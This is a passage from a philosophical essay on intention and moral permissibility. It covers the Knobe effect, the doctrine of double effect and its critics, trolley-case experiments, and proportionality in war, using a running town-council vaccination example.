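
The Knobe effect threatens any moral rule that treats intended harm differently from foreseen harm. Such a rule assumes that people can first find out whether an agent intended a harm and then use the answer to judge the act. If people instead judge the act first and describe the intention to match, applying the rule only repeats a verdict they have already reached.

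The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and into a workman. Many people would say that he intended the workman's death, but they would not say this of someone who diverts the trolley in the same way to save five people. Yet the death contributes no more to saving the flower than to saving the five.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman replied that people's answers in the experiments reflect how conversation works more than the concept of intention. They argued that saying the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, so people say that he harmed it intentionally. If this is right, the effect should disappear once people have another way of blaming him. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported in 2021 that it did. They offered participants a statement that the chairman did not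 harm the environment intentionally but harmed it knowingly and deserved blame, and participants tended to agree with it.

Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people were agreeing with the blame and overlooking the denial that the harm was intentional. They asked 67 participants to rank four statements, which combined "intentional" or "not intentional" with "blameworthy" or "not blameworthy". Participants could blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional, but 52 per cent ranked "intentional and blameworthy" first, compared with 21 per cent for "not intentional but blameworthy". In a second study, 250 participants rated each statement about the same whether they saw it alone or with the other three. This is good evidence that most people mean what they say about the chairman.

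People might still have a sensible reason for saying that the chairman harms the environment intentionally. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposed that they regard the harm as a cost he accepts in return for profit, and that they think of costs as incurred intentionally. His best evidence involves no wrongdoing. Most people say that a customer who pays an extra dollar for the drink he wants pays it intentionally, but fewer say that he intentionally obtains a free cup that comes with the drink. But the chairman says he does not care about the environment, so the damage is not a cost to him.

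*Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017) proposes instead that people infer what an agent wanted from how good his reasons were. In three experiments with a total of 660 participants, people judged unjustified harms to be more intentional than justified ones. When the agent had a compelling reason, such as ransoming his daughter from kidnappers, participants thought he intended the harm only weakly, if at all. It can be reasonable to infer a person's desires from the risks he imposes on others. But an observer who reasons this way has to decide whether the harm was justified before deciding whether the agent intended it, which is the order the critics objected to.

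A better defence starts from the wording of Knobe's question, which was whether the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally*, not whether he *intended* to harm it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman treats the relation between the two as an open problem, and on his analysis an agent can sometimes bring about a side effect intentionally. People who call the harm intentional may therefore agree that the chairman was not aiming at it. This defence is incomplete, because Robbins and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same asymmetry with the words "intention" and "intending", and even with words for knowledge and desire.

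Neither Bratman's marks nor the removal test depends on whether an effect is good or bad. If the programme had left the environment unharmed, the chairman would not have looked for another way to harm it, and the company would have made the same profit. The harm is therefore a side effect by both tests, and so is the help. The workman's death is also a side effect, whether the trolley would otherwise have hit five people or a flower. Knobe remarked that ordinary usage is not the final authority. People who apply an explicit test can correct their first reaction.

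They cannot correct it as easily when the issue is closeness, because someone has to decide whether "drained" and "dead" are one fact or two. A council member who is already horrified by the plasma option will probably see one fact, and a member who favours it will see two.

### Welcome side effects

The chairman's help to the environment is a side effect partly because he has no interest in it. Most people do care about the good they do. Some philosophers hold that when a decent person knowingly does good, the good is not really a side effect for her. Others reply that an effect she welcomes can still be a side effect, because wanting something to happen is different from acting in order to make it happen.

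Bratman's marks support the second view in simple cases. The council is glad that vaccination will save 12 people from the second disease, but it did not choose any part of the plan in order to save them. If that disease died out on its own, the council would keep vaccinating, and if the vaccine failed to protect against it, the council would not look for another vaccine that did.

A welcome effect is harder to classify when it tips the decision. Frances Kamm imagines someone who wants to give a party for fun but doesn't want to clean up alone. The host goes ahead because she expects her guests to feel indebted and help her. Kamm says that the host acts *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. A critic could answer that their feeling indebted is part of her plan, because she relies on it and would not give the party otherwise. The removal test does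 not settle the matter. If the guests didn't feel indebted, she would still have fun but would have to clean up alone, and whether she would have achieved her goal depends on whether it was a party or a party with help afterwards.

A council that would have chosen isolation if not for the 12 lives is in a similar position. One could test whether saving them has become a second goal by asking what the council would do if the vaccine turned out not to protect them. If it would simply return to isolation, it treated the 12 lives only as a point in favour of vaccination. If it would look for another way to save them, saving them was one of its goals. How far saving such lives can help justify the 5 deaths is a separate question.

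An agent can also welcome a side effect without intending it. People often say that a doctor may give a dying patient strong painkillers even if they shorten his life, and they sometimes add that an earlier death would not be unwelcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that opioids rarely shorten life when doctors use them properly. It adds that if the patient himself wants to die sooner, his death may be a benefit to him, and then there is no harmful side effect to justify. If the doctor alone would welcome his death, it is still a harm, but her feelings do not show that she intends it. She does intend it if she would raise a comfortable patient's dose because he was still alive, but not if she would leave the dose alone, even if she would be relieved when he died.

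## The doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. A council member who accepts the doctrine could vote for a vaccine that will kill 5 people and still refuse to kill one man for his plasma.

### From Aquinas to Mangan

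The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence. Augustine had argued that a private person may not kill an attacker to save himself. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But the defender acts unlawfully if he uses more force than he needs.

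Catholic theologians later turned this argument into a general principle. *Reevaluating Double Effect* (Rovie, 2006) credits Jean Pierre Gury with applying it to all of moral theology in the mid-nineteenth century. Rovie considers the modern doctrine quite different from what Aquinas wrote, and *Double-Effect Reasoning* (Kaczor, 1998) also argues that its character changed. One difference is that Aquinas asks whether the defender used more force than necessary, while the modern doctrine requires the good to be great enough to justify the harm.

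The Jesuit Joseph Mangan gave the best-known modern statement in 1949. An agent who foresees that an act will have a good effect and a bad one may perform it only if it meets four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not a means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

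The condition on the act excludes acts that are wrong whatever their effects. If perjury is wrong in itself, a witness cannot use the doctrine to defend lying under oath to save a friend. The condition on intention excludes a doctor's giving a patient painkillers because she wants him dead, even if they also relieve his pain. The condition on means excludes the terror bomber's attack on civilians. It overlaps with the condition on intention, since an agent intends her means, but the condition on intention also covers harm that an agent wants for its own sake. Finally, proportionality excludes treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The doctor might intend only to relieve the pain, but that pain is not a grave enough reason to cause a death.

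Vaccination meets the conditions on the act, intention and means. Giving a vaccine is not wrong in itself, the council does not want anyone to die from it, and the residents survive the outbreak because they are immune. Whether the good is proportionate to the 5 deaths depends on which goods count.

The plasma case is harder to classify. Seizing a man and draining his plasma is an assault, so one could say that the act is wrong in itself. But that explanation makes his death almost irrelevant. It would still be an assault if he woke up unharmed an hour later, yet many people would allow it to save 90 lives. They object mainly to killing him, and the problem of closeness makes it unclear whether the council would intend his death. The case supports Mangan's warning, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, that the principle is "not an inflexible rule or mathematical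 formula".

### Accepting a cost to reduce the harm

An agent could meet all four conditions and still be careless about the people she harms. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that besides not intending to kill civilians, soldiers must try to kill fewer of them, and must accept some extra risk or give up some advantage to do so. One of his examples comes from a First World War soldier's memoir. Before throwing bombs into village cellars, the soldiers shouted a warning in case civilians were inside, although this gave any enemy there a chance to shoot first.

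Customary international humanitarian law contains similar duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites rules requiring attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, to warn them unless circumstances prevent it, and to move those under their control away from military targets as far as feasible. Philosophers rarely mention these duties when they describe the tactical bomber.

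The council would therefore have to pay for tests to find out who is likely to react badly to the vaccine, even if it could have spent the money on something else the town wants. If it could identify the 5 in advance, it would have to leave them out.

### Two strengths of the doctrine

The traditional Catholic form of the doctrine includes an absolute constraint against intentionally killing an innocent person, however much good it would do. Elizabeth Anscombe relied on this version when she opposed Oxford University's honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019) explains, this version allowed her to condemn the bombing of cities without becoming a pacifist.

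Many secular philosophers prefer a weaker version, on which intended harm needs more justification than foreseen harm. For example, it might permit killing one person as a side effect if that saves at least 5 people, but permit killing one as a means only if that saves at least 1,000. The council then could not kill the man to save 90 people, but could kill him to save 1,000. The absolute version forbids killing him however many people it would save.

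### Quinn on using people

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguishes two kinds of harmful agency. In *direct* agency, the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further a purpose through that involvement, and the involvement leads to harm. In *indirect* agency, the agent either does not deliberately involve the victim or does so in a way that does not contribute to the harm. Quinn holds that direct agency needs more justification because it treats the victim as if he were available for the agent's purposes.

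The distinction also applies when an agent fails to help someone. Suppose a doctor has one supply of a drug, and can use it all on one patient or divide it among five others. Most people think she may save the five. But it seems wrong for her to withhold the drug from a patient so that she can watch the disease kill him and learn how to cure five people who have a new strain of it. The doctor lets one patient die in both cases, but she makes use of his illness only in the second.

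On Quinn's account, the plasma case is clearly one of direct agency. The council deliberately involves the man to get his plasma, and taking it kills him. This is direct agency whether his being drained and his being dead are one fact or two.

Vaccination is less straightforward, because the council also deliberately involves the 5 residents who die. It vaccinates them to make them immune, and the vaccine kills them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about dangerous surgery, which a surgeon performs to lower a patient's risk of death. If the patient dies, the surgeon's direct agency has harmed him, although she may have done nothing wrong.

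The best reply relies on Quinn's reason for the distinction. A surgeon who operates on a patient with his consent and for his own good does not treat him as available for someone else's purposes. Neither does the council when it vaccinates residents who agree to a vaccine that lowers their own risk. But if the council forced people to be vaccinated for the sake of others, the objection to plasma would also apply to vaccination, at least to some degree. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless (2014) build their own secular version of the doctrine on Quinn's distinction.

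### Do intentions affect what is permissible?

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, observes that many moral beliefs that have been fairly stable across times and cultures seem to presuppose that an agent's intention can affect whether her act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon deny that it can, at least in the way the doctrine claims. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

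1. Whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against doing it.
2. These reasons are facts about the situation, such as who will live or die and what they have agreed to.
3. The agent's intention is not one of these facts. It reflects which of them she treated as reasons.
4. A bad intention can therefore show that she deliberated badly, but it cannot make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

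Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers or one, and the one is her rival. She saves the five, partly because she wants her rival to drown. Her motive reflects badly on her, but letting the five drown would hardly have been better.

Thomson also imagined a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs. It would be strange to tell him that it depends on what he would intend, as if he could find the answer by looking inward. Holton quotes a legal version in *Moral resolutions, temptation, and the doctrine of double effect*, in which someone asks whether the law permits a doctor to inject a lethal dose, and the adviser says he cannot tell until he knows what the doctor would intend. Surely the answer should depend on the patient's condition and wishes.

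In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon proposes an explanation of why terror bombing is wrong that doesn't depend on the bomber's intentions. On his account, the rules of war permit deadly force only when it can be expected to bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and frightening the enemy by killing civilians does not count as one. The terror bomber therefore has no justification, whatever he intends.

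A related argument is that people cannot choose their intentions, so morality cannot require them to. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you $1m if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. You probably could not form the intention just to get the money.

In *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, Nye accepts this argument but thinks it misses the main problem. He argues that even if people could choose their intentions, those intentions would matter far less than other people's lives. In a variation on the rival case, someone promises to rescue a child if you save the five swimmers partly intending your rival to die. Your rival will drown either way. Refusing would mean caring more about keeping your own intentions pure than about the child's life.

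### What defenders reply

Some defenders of the doctrine say that Thomson misunderstands how intentions enter it. FitzPatrick (2003) argues in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* that distinguishing types (kinds of thing) from tokens (their particular instances) removes the apparent absurdity. One way to use this distinction is to ask whether someone could do what the agent is doing as part of any acceptable plan, instead of asking what this particular agent has in mind. The lifeguard may save the five because a decent person could save them without wanting anyone to drown. The terror bomber is not permitted to bomb the school if the only defense of the bombing is the good that the deaths would do.

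This is a good answer to the case of the pilot, who can work out whether an acceptable plan exists without examining his own motives. The drawback is that a pilot who bombs a munitions plant because he hates the children next door would also be acting permissibly, as long as the military reasons for bombing it were good enough. The agent's actual intention would then no longer decide whether the act is permissible, which is much of what Thomson and Scanlon wanted to show.

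Another reply is that a person deciding what to do chooses her intentions rather than discovering them. A pilot who asks whether he may kill civilians to frighten the enemy is asking about a plan that will affect what he does later. Bratman's terror bomber, for example, follows the children if they move to another building. Scanlon can accept that intentions help predict what an agent will do, but he would add that the plan is wrong because the pilot would go after the children.

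In *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Moschella argues that critics take the doctrine out of its context, the natural law tradition that descends from Aristotle and Aquinas. This effectively answers the charge that the doctrine has no rationale, but it will not persuade people who reject natural law theory. In *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Wołk (2025) suggests that Scanlon may overlook how useful the doctrine is in practical dilemmas, but concludes that Scanlon's own approach, which separates an act's permissibility from its meaning and from blame, is a viable alternative.

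### Nye on benefits at others' expense

Nye keeps a version of the doctrine without intentions. He thinks its root idea is that it is harder to justify benefiting some people *at the expense of* others than benefiting some *instead of* others. This does not depend on what the agent believes or wants. If you learned that the makers of your favourite food killed children to produce it, you would be glad to have found out, so that you could stop eating it, rather than wish you had stayed ignorant and gone on eating it innocently.

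The simplest statement of this idea has an absurd result. Suppose you can save either two swimmers or one other, and if the one drowns, surgeons will use his organs to save three patients. If the patients' benefiting from his death were a reason against letting him drown, it could be permissible to let him drown when his death did no good but wrong when it saved three people.

Nye avoids this by claiming that when a benefit depends on a harm, this weakens the reasons *for* an act instead of adding a reason *against* it. He compares it to a promise made under duress, where the duress is not a reason to break the promise but makes the promise a weaker reason to do what one promised. In the swimming case, saving two swimmers is enough to justify letting one drown. The benefit to the three patients counts for little, but it does not weaken the case for saving the two.

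For the council, the reason against taking the man's plasma is simply that he will die. The 90 lives are a weak reason in favour, because these people would be saved through harm to him. Taking the plasma is wrong only if each of the 90 lives counts for less than a ninetieth of his. This discount is very large, but Nye says that for serious harms the weakening should be "massive".

Vaccination fares better because its benefits keep almost all of their weight. Most residents are protected by their own injections, not by the injections that kill the 5. Herd immunity complicates this slightly, since each injection also protects other people.

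Suppose a doctor is secretly about to drain the immune man, and a council member could stop him with a phone call. Nye thinks his account explains why she should make the call, and that a rule against killing does not. If she were forbidden to kill the man but free to let the doctor do it, the rule would seem to be about keeping her free of guilt. On his account, she should call because the 90 would benefit at the man's expense whether she or the doctor killed him.

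But Nye gives up some of the verdicts that made the doctrine attractive. He doubts it is permissible to kill one person as a side effect of saving five. Driving over someone trapped on the road, even if it were the only way to reach five drowning people, seems to him about as abhorrent as pushing a man in front of a trolley. He thinks tactical bombing in the real world is usually easier to justify than terror bombing only because it is more likely to do good and less likely to do harm.

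### Do other principles do the work?

Alison McIntyre, in *Doing Away with Double Effect* (2001), objects that the doctrine's standard examples have little in common. She argues that other principles fully explain the verdict in each one. A doctor may give a dying patient strong drugs because the patient is in severe pain and wants them. A victim may fight back because the attacker is threatening her life. These reasons concern consent and self-defence, and neither follows from the distinction between means and side effects.

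Some examples seem to be on the wrong side of the distinction. Defenders of the doctrine say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends foresees his death without intending it. But Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else pushed him onto the grenade for the same purpose, we would say that this person intended to harm him. The soldier's body shields his friends in the same way in both cases, so his choice seems to be what matters.

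McIntyre's objection works well for cases where the victim consents or is responsible for the threat, but less well when someone harms an innocent person who has not consented. The immune man and the residents whom the vaccine may kill all have a right not to be killed, so a critic who appeals to that right still needs to explain why the council may risk killing the residents but may not kill him. Consent may be the explanation if the residents have all agreed to the vaccine. Otherwise, something like Quinn's distinction is still useful.

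### The loop and triple effect

In the trolley cases, most people think a bystander may divert the trolley from five people to one, but many think it wrong to push a big man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The doctrine explains the difference because only the man on the footbridge is used as a means of saving the five.

Thomson challenged this explanation with her *loop* case, in which the side track curves back towards the five. The trolley would go round and kill them from the other direction if it did not hit a large man on the loop, so by the removal test, hitting him is now a means of saving them. Yet Thomson thought that the extra track could not make a major moral difference. She later concluded that a bystander should not divert the trolley even in the original case.

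Frances Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect* is meant to allow diverting the trolley in both cases. Besides effects an agent intends and effects she merely foresees, it includes effects *because of which* she acts but which she does not aim to produce, such as the guests' feeling indebted in Kamm's party example. In the loop case, the bystander diverts the trolley to remove the threat already heading for the five. This creates a new threat, since the trolley could come round and hit them from behind, but hitting the man will stop it. The bystander would not divert the trolley if it would not hit the man, but on Kamm's account he does not divert it *in order to* hit him. According to Kamm, such an act can be permissible if the good is great enough.

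One way to test this is to ask what the bystander would be committed to doing if the man started to walk off the track. Someone who intended the trolley to hit him would have a reason to hold him there. Someone who diverts the trolley only because it will hit him has no such reason and can leave the switch alone. A critic will reply that the trolley is a single threat throughout, so sending it round a loop doesn't save the five unless something stops it, and the man's body does that.

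Whatever we make of the loop, triple effect does not help the council. The council would have to find the immune man, seize him and drain him, all in order to get his plasma. He does not just happen to be somewhere that makes another plan work.

### Experiments on the trolley cases

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 people's responses to all three cases, collected through the Moral Machine website. Each participant saw the cases in random order, with pictures of both outcomes, and chose what the man at the switch or on the bridge should do. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. Support for the sacrifice ranked in the same order in every country.

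The consistency is impressive, but the percentages depend on who takes part. Of the roughly 20,000 people who also answered questions about themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Some earlier studies found a far wider gap, with about 85 per cent accepting the sacrifice in the switch case and 12 per cent in the footbridge case.

In the footbridge case, unlike the switch case, the agent uses the man as a means and also pushes him with his own hands. Awad and colleagues found that support fell by 9 percentage points from switch to loop, where the one person's body stops the trolley, and by another 21 from loop to footbridge, where the agent has to push someone.

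Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, examined this problem in a meta-analysis of 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They included only studies that compared judgments of what someone should do when a bad outcome was a means and when it was a side effect. They separated studies in which causing the outcome as a means involved personal contact, such as pushing, from those in which it did not. For studies that used rating scales, the next table shows in standardised units how much worse people judged the outcome when it was a means.

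| Design | All studies | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each participant rated both kinds of case | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Each participant rated one kind of case | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

Contact therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the difference. Studies that asked a yes-or-no question gave a similar result. Without contact, the odds of approving were about 2.2 times as high when the harm was a side effect. With contact, Feltz and May report an odds ratio of 19.48, but the figure it comes from lies outside its own confidence interval and is probably a misprint. The rest of their statistics imply an odds ratio of about 7.

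The small effect without contact is also hard to reproduce in individual studies. The cleanest comparison is between the loop case and a version with a heavy boulder behind the man that would stop the trolley even if he were not there. In one study, 56 per cent of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley in the loop case, and 72 per cent thought so when there was a boulder. Two later studies found no difference between the cases, with 89 per cent approving in both cases in one study and 77 per cent in the other. Feltz and May suspect that such studies were too small to detect the difference.

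It is unclear how to interpret the effect of contact. Pushing someone might simply make people notice that he is being used. People might instead react to a combination of features typical of violence. Or perhaps some people draw a sharp distinction between means and side effects while others draw none, and averaging their answers hides the difference. Cushman and Young (2011) offer evidence that the distinction affects moral judgments mainly by affecting whether people think the agent caused the harm intentionally. Ordinary judgments may therefore be closer to the traditional doctrine than to Nye's version, which makes no use of intentions, although the Knobe effect makes it harder to tell whether the judgment about intention or the moral judgment comes first.

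Such studies can test whether the doctrine explains what most people think, but not whether most people are right. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person in countries where it is easier to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. They suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the variation in people's answers is unrelated to whether the sacrifice is right. Nye goes further and refuses to treat judgments about particular cases as data for a moral theory, because indoctrination and confusion can distort them.

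But the results matter to philosophers who defend the doctrine by appealing to common judgments about cases. A weak effect without contact leaves them less to explain, and in some of the doctrine's traditional applications there may be no effect at all. Feltz and May report a series of experiments on euthanasia in which people's judgments did not depend on whether the patient's death was a means or a side effect. The most important factor was whether the patient had asked to die, as one would expect from McIntyre's objection.

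## Which good effects may justify a harm

Vaccination would prevent 80 outbreak deaths and save 12 people from the second disease, but it would also kill 5 residents. If the council counts the 12, vaccination saves a net 87 lives and isolation saves 76. If it leaves them out, vaccination saves a net 75, one fewer than isolation.

Vaccination saves more people than it kills only if the 12 are counted. Without them, choosing vaccination over isolation prevents only 4 more outbreak deaths and kills 5 people, which is a net loss even if killing is no worse than failing to save. When the 12 are included, the council saves 16 more people and kills 5.

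Applying Mangan's condition of proportionality means deciding which goods to weigh against the harm. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with war, which kills many people and can have benefits that nobody fought for.

### Hurka on the benefits of war

The simplest view is that every good effect counts. The just war theorist James Turner Johnson roughly holds this view, since he requires the total good that a war causes to outweigh the total evil. Hurka rejects it in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005). Suppose a country has a just cause for war, such as resisting an invasion, but is also in a recession that military spending would end, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. If the war would otherwise kill too many people to be proportionate, Hurka thinks the economic recovery cannot make it proportionate. He thinks the same of a boost to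 scientific research and of the satisfaction of soldiers who are tired of training and want to fight.

Hurka limits which good effects can help justify a war but places no such limit on the harms that count against it. For example, damage to the economy counts against a war even though an economic boost does not count in its favour.

His example is persuasive if the recovery only makes people richer. But recessions can also cause deaths, and if ending one would save more people than the war killed, the recovery is less obviously irrelevant.

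Hurka also thinks it would be too strict to count only the good that entitles a country to fight. He takes a distinction from Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim. A *sufficient* just cause, such as resisting aggression or stopping genocide, is enough to meet the just-cause requirement. A *contributing* just cause is not enough by itself, but adds to the case for a war that already has a sufficient cause. Hurka believes most people would say that the Taliban's repression of Afghan women did not justify an invasion. But once the Taliban had sheltered terrorists who attacked other countries, the prospect of ending that repression counted in favour of war.

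Similarly, a court may not imprison a man merely because he is likely to commit a crime, but once he has committed one, it may set his sentence partly to stop him from committing another. Likewise, Hurka thinks a country may not attack another just to destroy weapons the other might misuse some day, but that disarming Iraq became a legitimate aim after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

This arrangement can be abused if a sufficient cause can be trivial. In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka imagines a state that wrongly imprisons one foreign citizen. If that were a sufficient cause, the citizen's country could go to war and justify nearly all the killing by the benefits of disarmament. He therefore requires a sufficient cause to be serious as well as of the right type.

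Hurka admits that he can find no feature that all contributing causes share, so as far as he can see, they are just items on a list. His view is therefore hard to extend to a new case. For example, a town council could not use the list to decide whether to add protection against a second disease.

### How a benefit comes about

Economic benefits seem to count in some cases. Suppose that in 1990 Iraq had occupied Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and used its control of their oil to damage the world economy. Hurka thinks preventing that damage would have counted in favour of war because, as he explains in his 2005 article, the damage would have come from an act of aggression. If a country caused a recession by lawfully refusing to export its own oil, preventing the recession would not count.

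*Proportionality and Necessity* tentatively adds another explanation. Some goods may count if they result from achieving the just cause, but not if they result only from the means of achieving it. Ending Iraq's occupation of Kuwait would itself have protected the oil supply, whereas a war ends a recession through military spending, which is a means of fighting. The coalition that fought Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War also brought Arab and Western states together and helped to start the Oslo peace talks between Israel and the Palestinians. Hurka thinks these benefits did not count in the war's favour, because building the coalition was only a means of freeing Kuwait.

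By this test, the council should not count the 12 people saved from the second disease, because the injections that protect them are its means of stopping the outbreak. If the end of the outbreak instead freed hospital beds, and 12 other patients survived as a result, the council could count them. It is hard to see why this difference should matter, since the council would save 12 people either way. Hurka offers the test only for war and only for some goods, and the town example is a reason not to extend it much further.

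### The argument that McMahan withdrew

In 2004 and 2005, McMahan gave an argument for a stricter view than Hurka's. Hurka called it the No Sense Argument. McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, sets it out again and explains why he gave it up. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only certain types of good, those that make up a just cause, can justify the killing involved in war.
2. If any other good counted towards proportionality, it would help to justify that killing.
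3. But it makes no sense for a good that cannot justify killing to have a role in justifying it.
4. Therefore only goods that belong to the just cause, or help to achieve it, count towards proportionality.

The argument needs a further step, because a good that cannot justify a harm alone may still help to justify it, just as a thousand dollars can be part of the price of a house without being enough to buy it.

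McMahan's own counterexample is a government that restricts religious worship, censors the press, bans strikes, rigs elections and gives dissidents short prison sentences. Suppose none of these wrongs is serious enough to justify killing the officials responsible for it. But each official is responsible for many of them, and each wrong makes him liable to some harm. The harms he is liable to may together be as bad as death. Ending censorship can then be part of a just cause for revolution, though it could not be a just cause alone.

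This reason for withdrawing the argument does not help the 12, because the only good effects it lets us count are preventing or correcting wrongs, and a disease does not wrong anyone. McMahan's other reason is that he had failed to distinguish between harming people who are responsible for a threat and harming bystanders.

### Narrow and wide proportionality

A person is *liable* to a harm, in McMahan's sense, if his moral responsibility for a threat of unjustified harm to others means that inflicting the harm would not wrong him. A murderer is liable to be killed if that is the only way to stop him, but if shooting him in the leg would stop him, he is liable only to that. The harm must also not be excessive, given how much harm the person threatens and how responsible he is for it. This last requirement is *narrow proportionality*.

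Bystanders are not liable to be harmed, so harming them needs a lesser-evil justification, which is that it prevents far greater harm. *Wide proportionality* requires that the harm to them not exceed what this justification allows. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, points out that it differs greatly in strictness from *narrow proportionality*, which limits harm to people who are liable to some harm.

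| | Narrow proportionality | Wide proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Someone liable to some harm | Someone not liable to the harm |
| Justification | His responsibility for a threat | The act prevents far greater harm |
| Permissible amount of harm | Can be greater than the harm prevented | Must be much less than the harm prevented |
| Goods that count | Preventing or correcting wrongs for which he is responsible | Can include goods unconnected with any wrong |

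The No Sense Argument is correct about narrow proportionality. An invading soldier may be liable to be killed to stop the invasion, but he cannot be liable to be killed to end a recession that he did nothing to cause. The argument is no reason to exclude goods like ending a recession when the victims are bystanders, because the justification for harming bystanders does not depend on their responsibility.

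McMahan returns to Hurka's example of the Second World War. He thinks that if American entry into the war had made some Americans poorer and others much richer, the gains could have justified the losses. This is plausible, but it weighs economic gains only against economic losses. Hurka claimed that economic gains cannot justify killing, and McMahan agrees that some goods carry no weight against certain kinds of harm.

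McMahan's 2016 chapter goes further with a case in which people in one country are starving, and a neighbouring country could relieve the famine only by imposing great hardship, though not starvation, on its own people. McMahan thinks that even if the neighbour is entitled to refuse, the starving country might still be justified in taking the food by force. It would have no just cause in his sense, because nobody it attacked would be liable to attack. But the famine could be so much worse than the harm of the war that going to war would be the lesser evil.

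A good must also be impartial to count towards a lesser-evil justification. Someone who murders a rich uncle cannot offset the death with the inheritance, which is good only for the murderer.

### Kamm's cases

In *Ethics for Enemies*, Frances Kamm replied to the No Sense Argument with a series of cases. In one, country A attacks country B. To stop the attack, B must kill more of A's soldiers than its own defence can justify. But if B does not resist, a third country will be emboldened to attack A and will kill all of these soldiers and many other people. Kamm thinks B may fight, even though protecting A from the third country is not part of B's just cause.

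McMahan agrees but suggests two explanations. One is that B does not really harm the soldiers if they would have died at about the same time anyway, because proportionality compares what happens to people with what would have happened if nobody had resisted the attack. The other is a *combined justification*, in which the soldiers are liable to some harm because they took part in the invasion, and the rest is the lesser evil because B's resistance saves many others.

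In another of Kamm's cases, bombing a munitions store reduces the local food supply but also frightens off criminals who would have killed everyone in the area. The bombing saves the lives of the same people who lose food. McMahan thinks the benefit then only has to be greater than the harm, not far greater, since nobody is worse off overall.

The hardest cases are when some people die and others benefit. Suppose a country would be justified in killing at most 100 civilians as a side effect of achieving its just cause, but the only available attack would kill 110 and also happen to save 200 other civilians. Kamm thinks the attack may be permissible, because the 200 lives saved can help to justify the 10 extra deaths. But if another attack would achieve the just cause and kill only 100, she thinks the country must choose that attack, even though the 200 will then die. On her view, benefits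 outside the just cause can help to justify harm that the cause requires, but a country may not cause additional harm to obtain them.

Kamm adds that the agent must act *because* the attack will save the 200 and not *in order to* save them, the same distinction she drew about the host who gives a party. This condition is hard to defend because, as McMahan says, if intending a benefit affects its weight at all, it should make the benefit count for more.

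McMahan accepts that the country has a weaker case for killing the extra 10 when it could achieve its just cause without killing them. One of his reasons is that their deaths would then be a means of saving the 200. This does not seem right if the noise of the explosion saves the 200 by scaring away a gang of murderers. The 200 would be just as safe if the 10 survived, so the deaths are a side effect by the removal test.

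He also proposes a simpler and more convincing condition. If the country could permissibly kill 10 people in a separate act that saved 200, and could permissibly kill 100 to achieve its just cause, then it may do both in a single act, as long as that act has all the same good effects and no further bad ones.

### Should the council count the 12?

None of the 5 residents is liable to be killed, so the council needs to use only the standard of wide proportionality. Saving people from a disease is good from anyone's point of view and is the same kind of good as the council's goal. The reasons for ignoring the end of a recession therefore do not apply to it.

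Kamm's view may still count against vaccination, because isolation would prevent nearly as many outbreak deaths without killing anyone. Preventing 4 more outbreak deaths than isolation would does not justify killing 5 people. To justify vaccination, the council would have to rely on the 12, much as the country in Kamm's case would have to rely on the 200 to justify the more destructive attack.

On McMahan's view, the council may count the 4 and the 12 together if saving 16 people can justify killing 5 as a side effect. This seems the better approach, since a council that refused to count the 12 would treat their deaths as less important only because they had a different disease. But counting them does not settle how many lives the council must save to justify each death it causes.

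The choice of baseline affects where this comparison enters. Compared with doing nothing, vaccination looks clearly proportionate even without the 12, because it prevents 80 deaths and causes 5. *Proportionality and Necessity* argues that the baseline for a war should be the least beneficial alternative that is morally permissible. Otherwise war would be harder to justify for a country that would have spent the money on its poor than for one that would have spent it on tax cuts for the rich. If the council has a duty to fight the outbreak, doing nothing is not permissible, and isolation could become the baseline, in which case vaccination would not be proportionate without the 12.

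### Military advantage in the law of war

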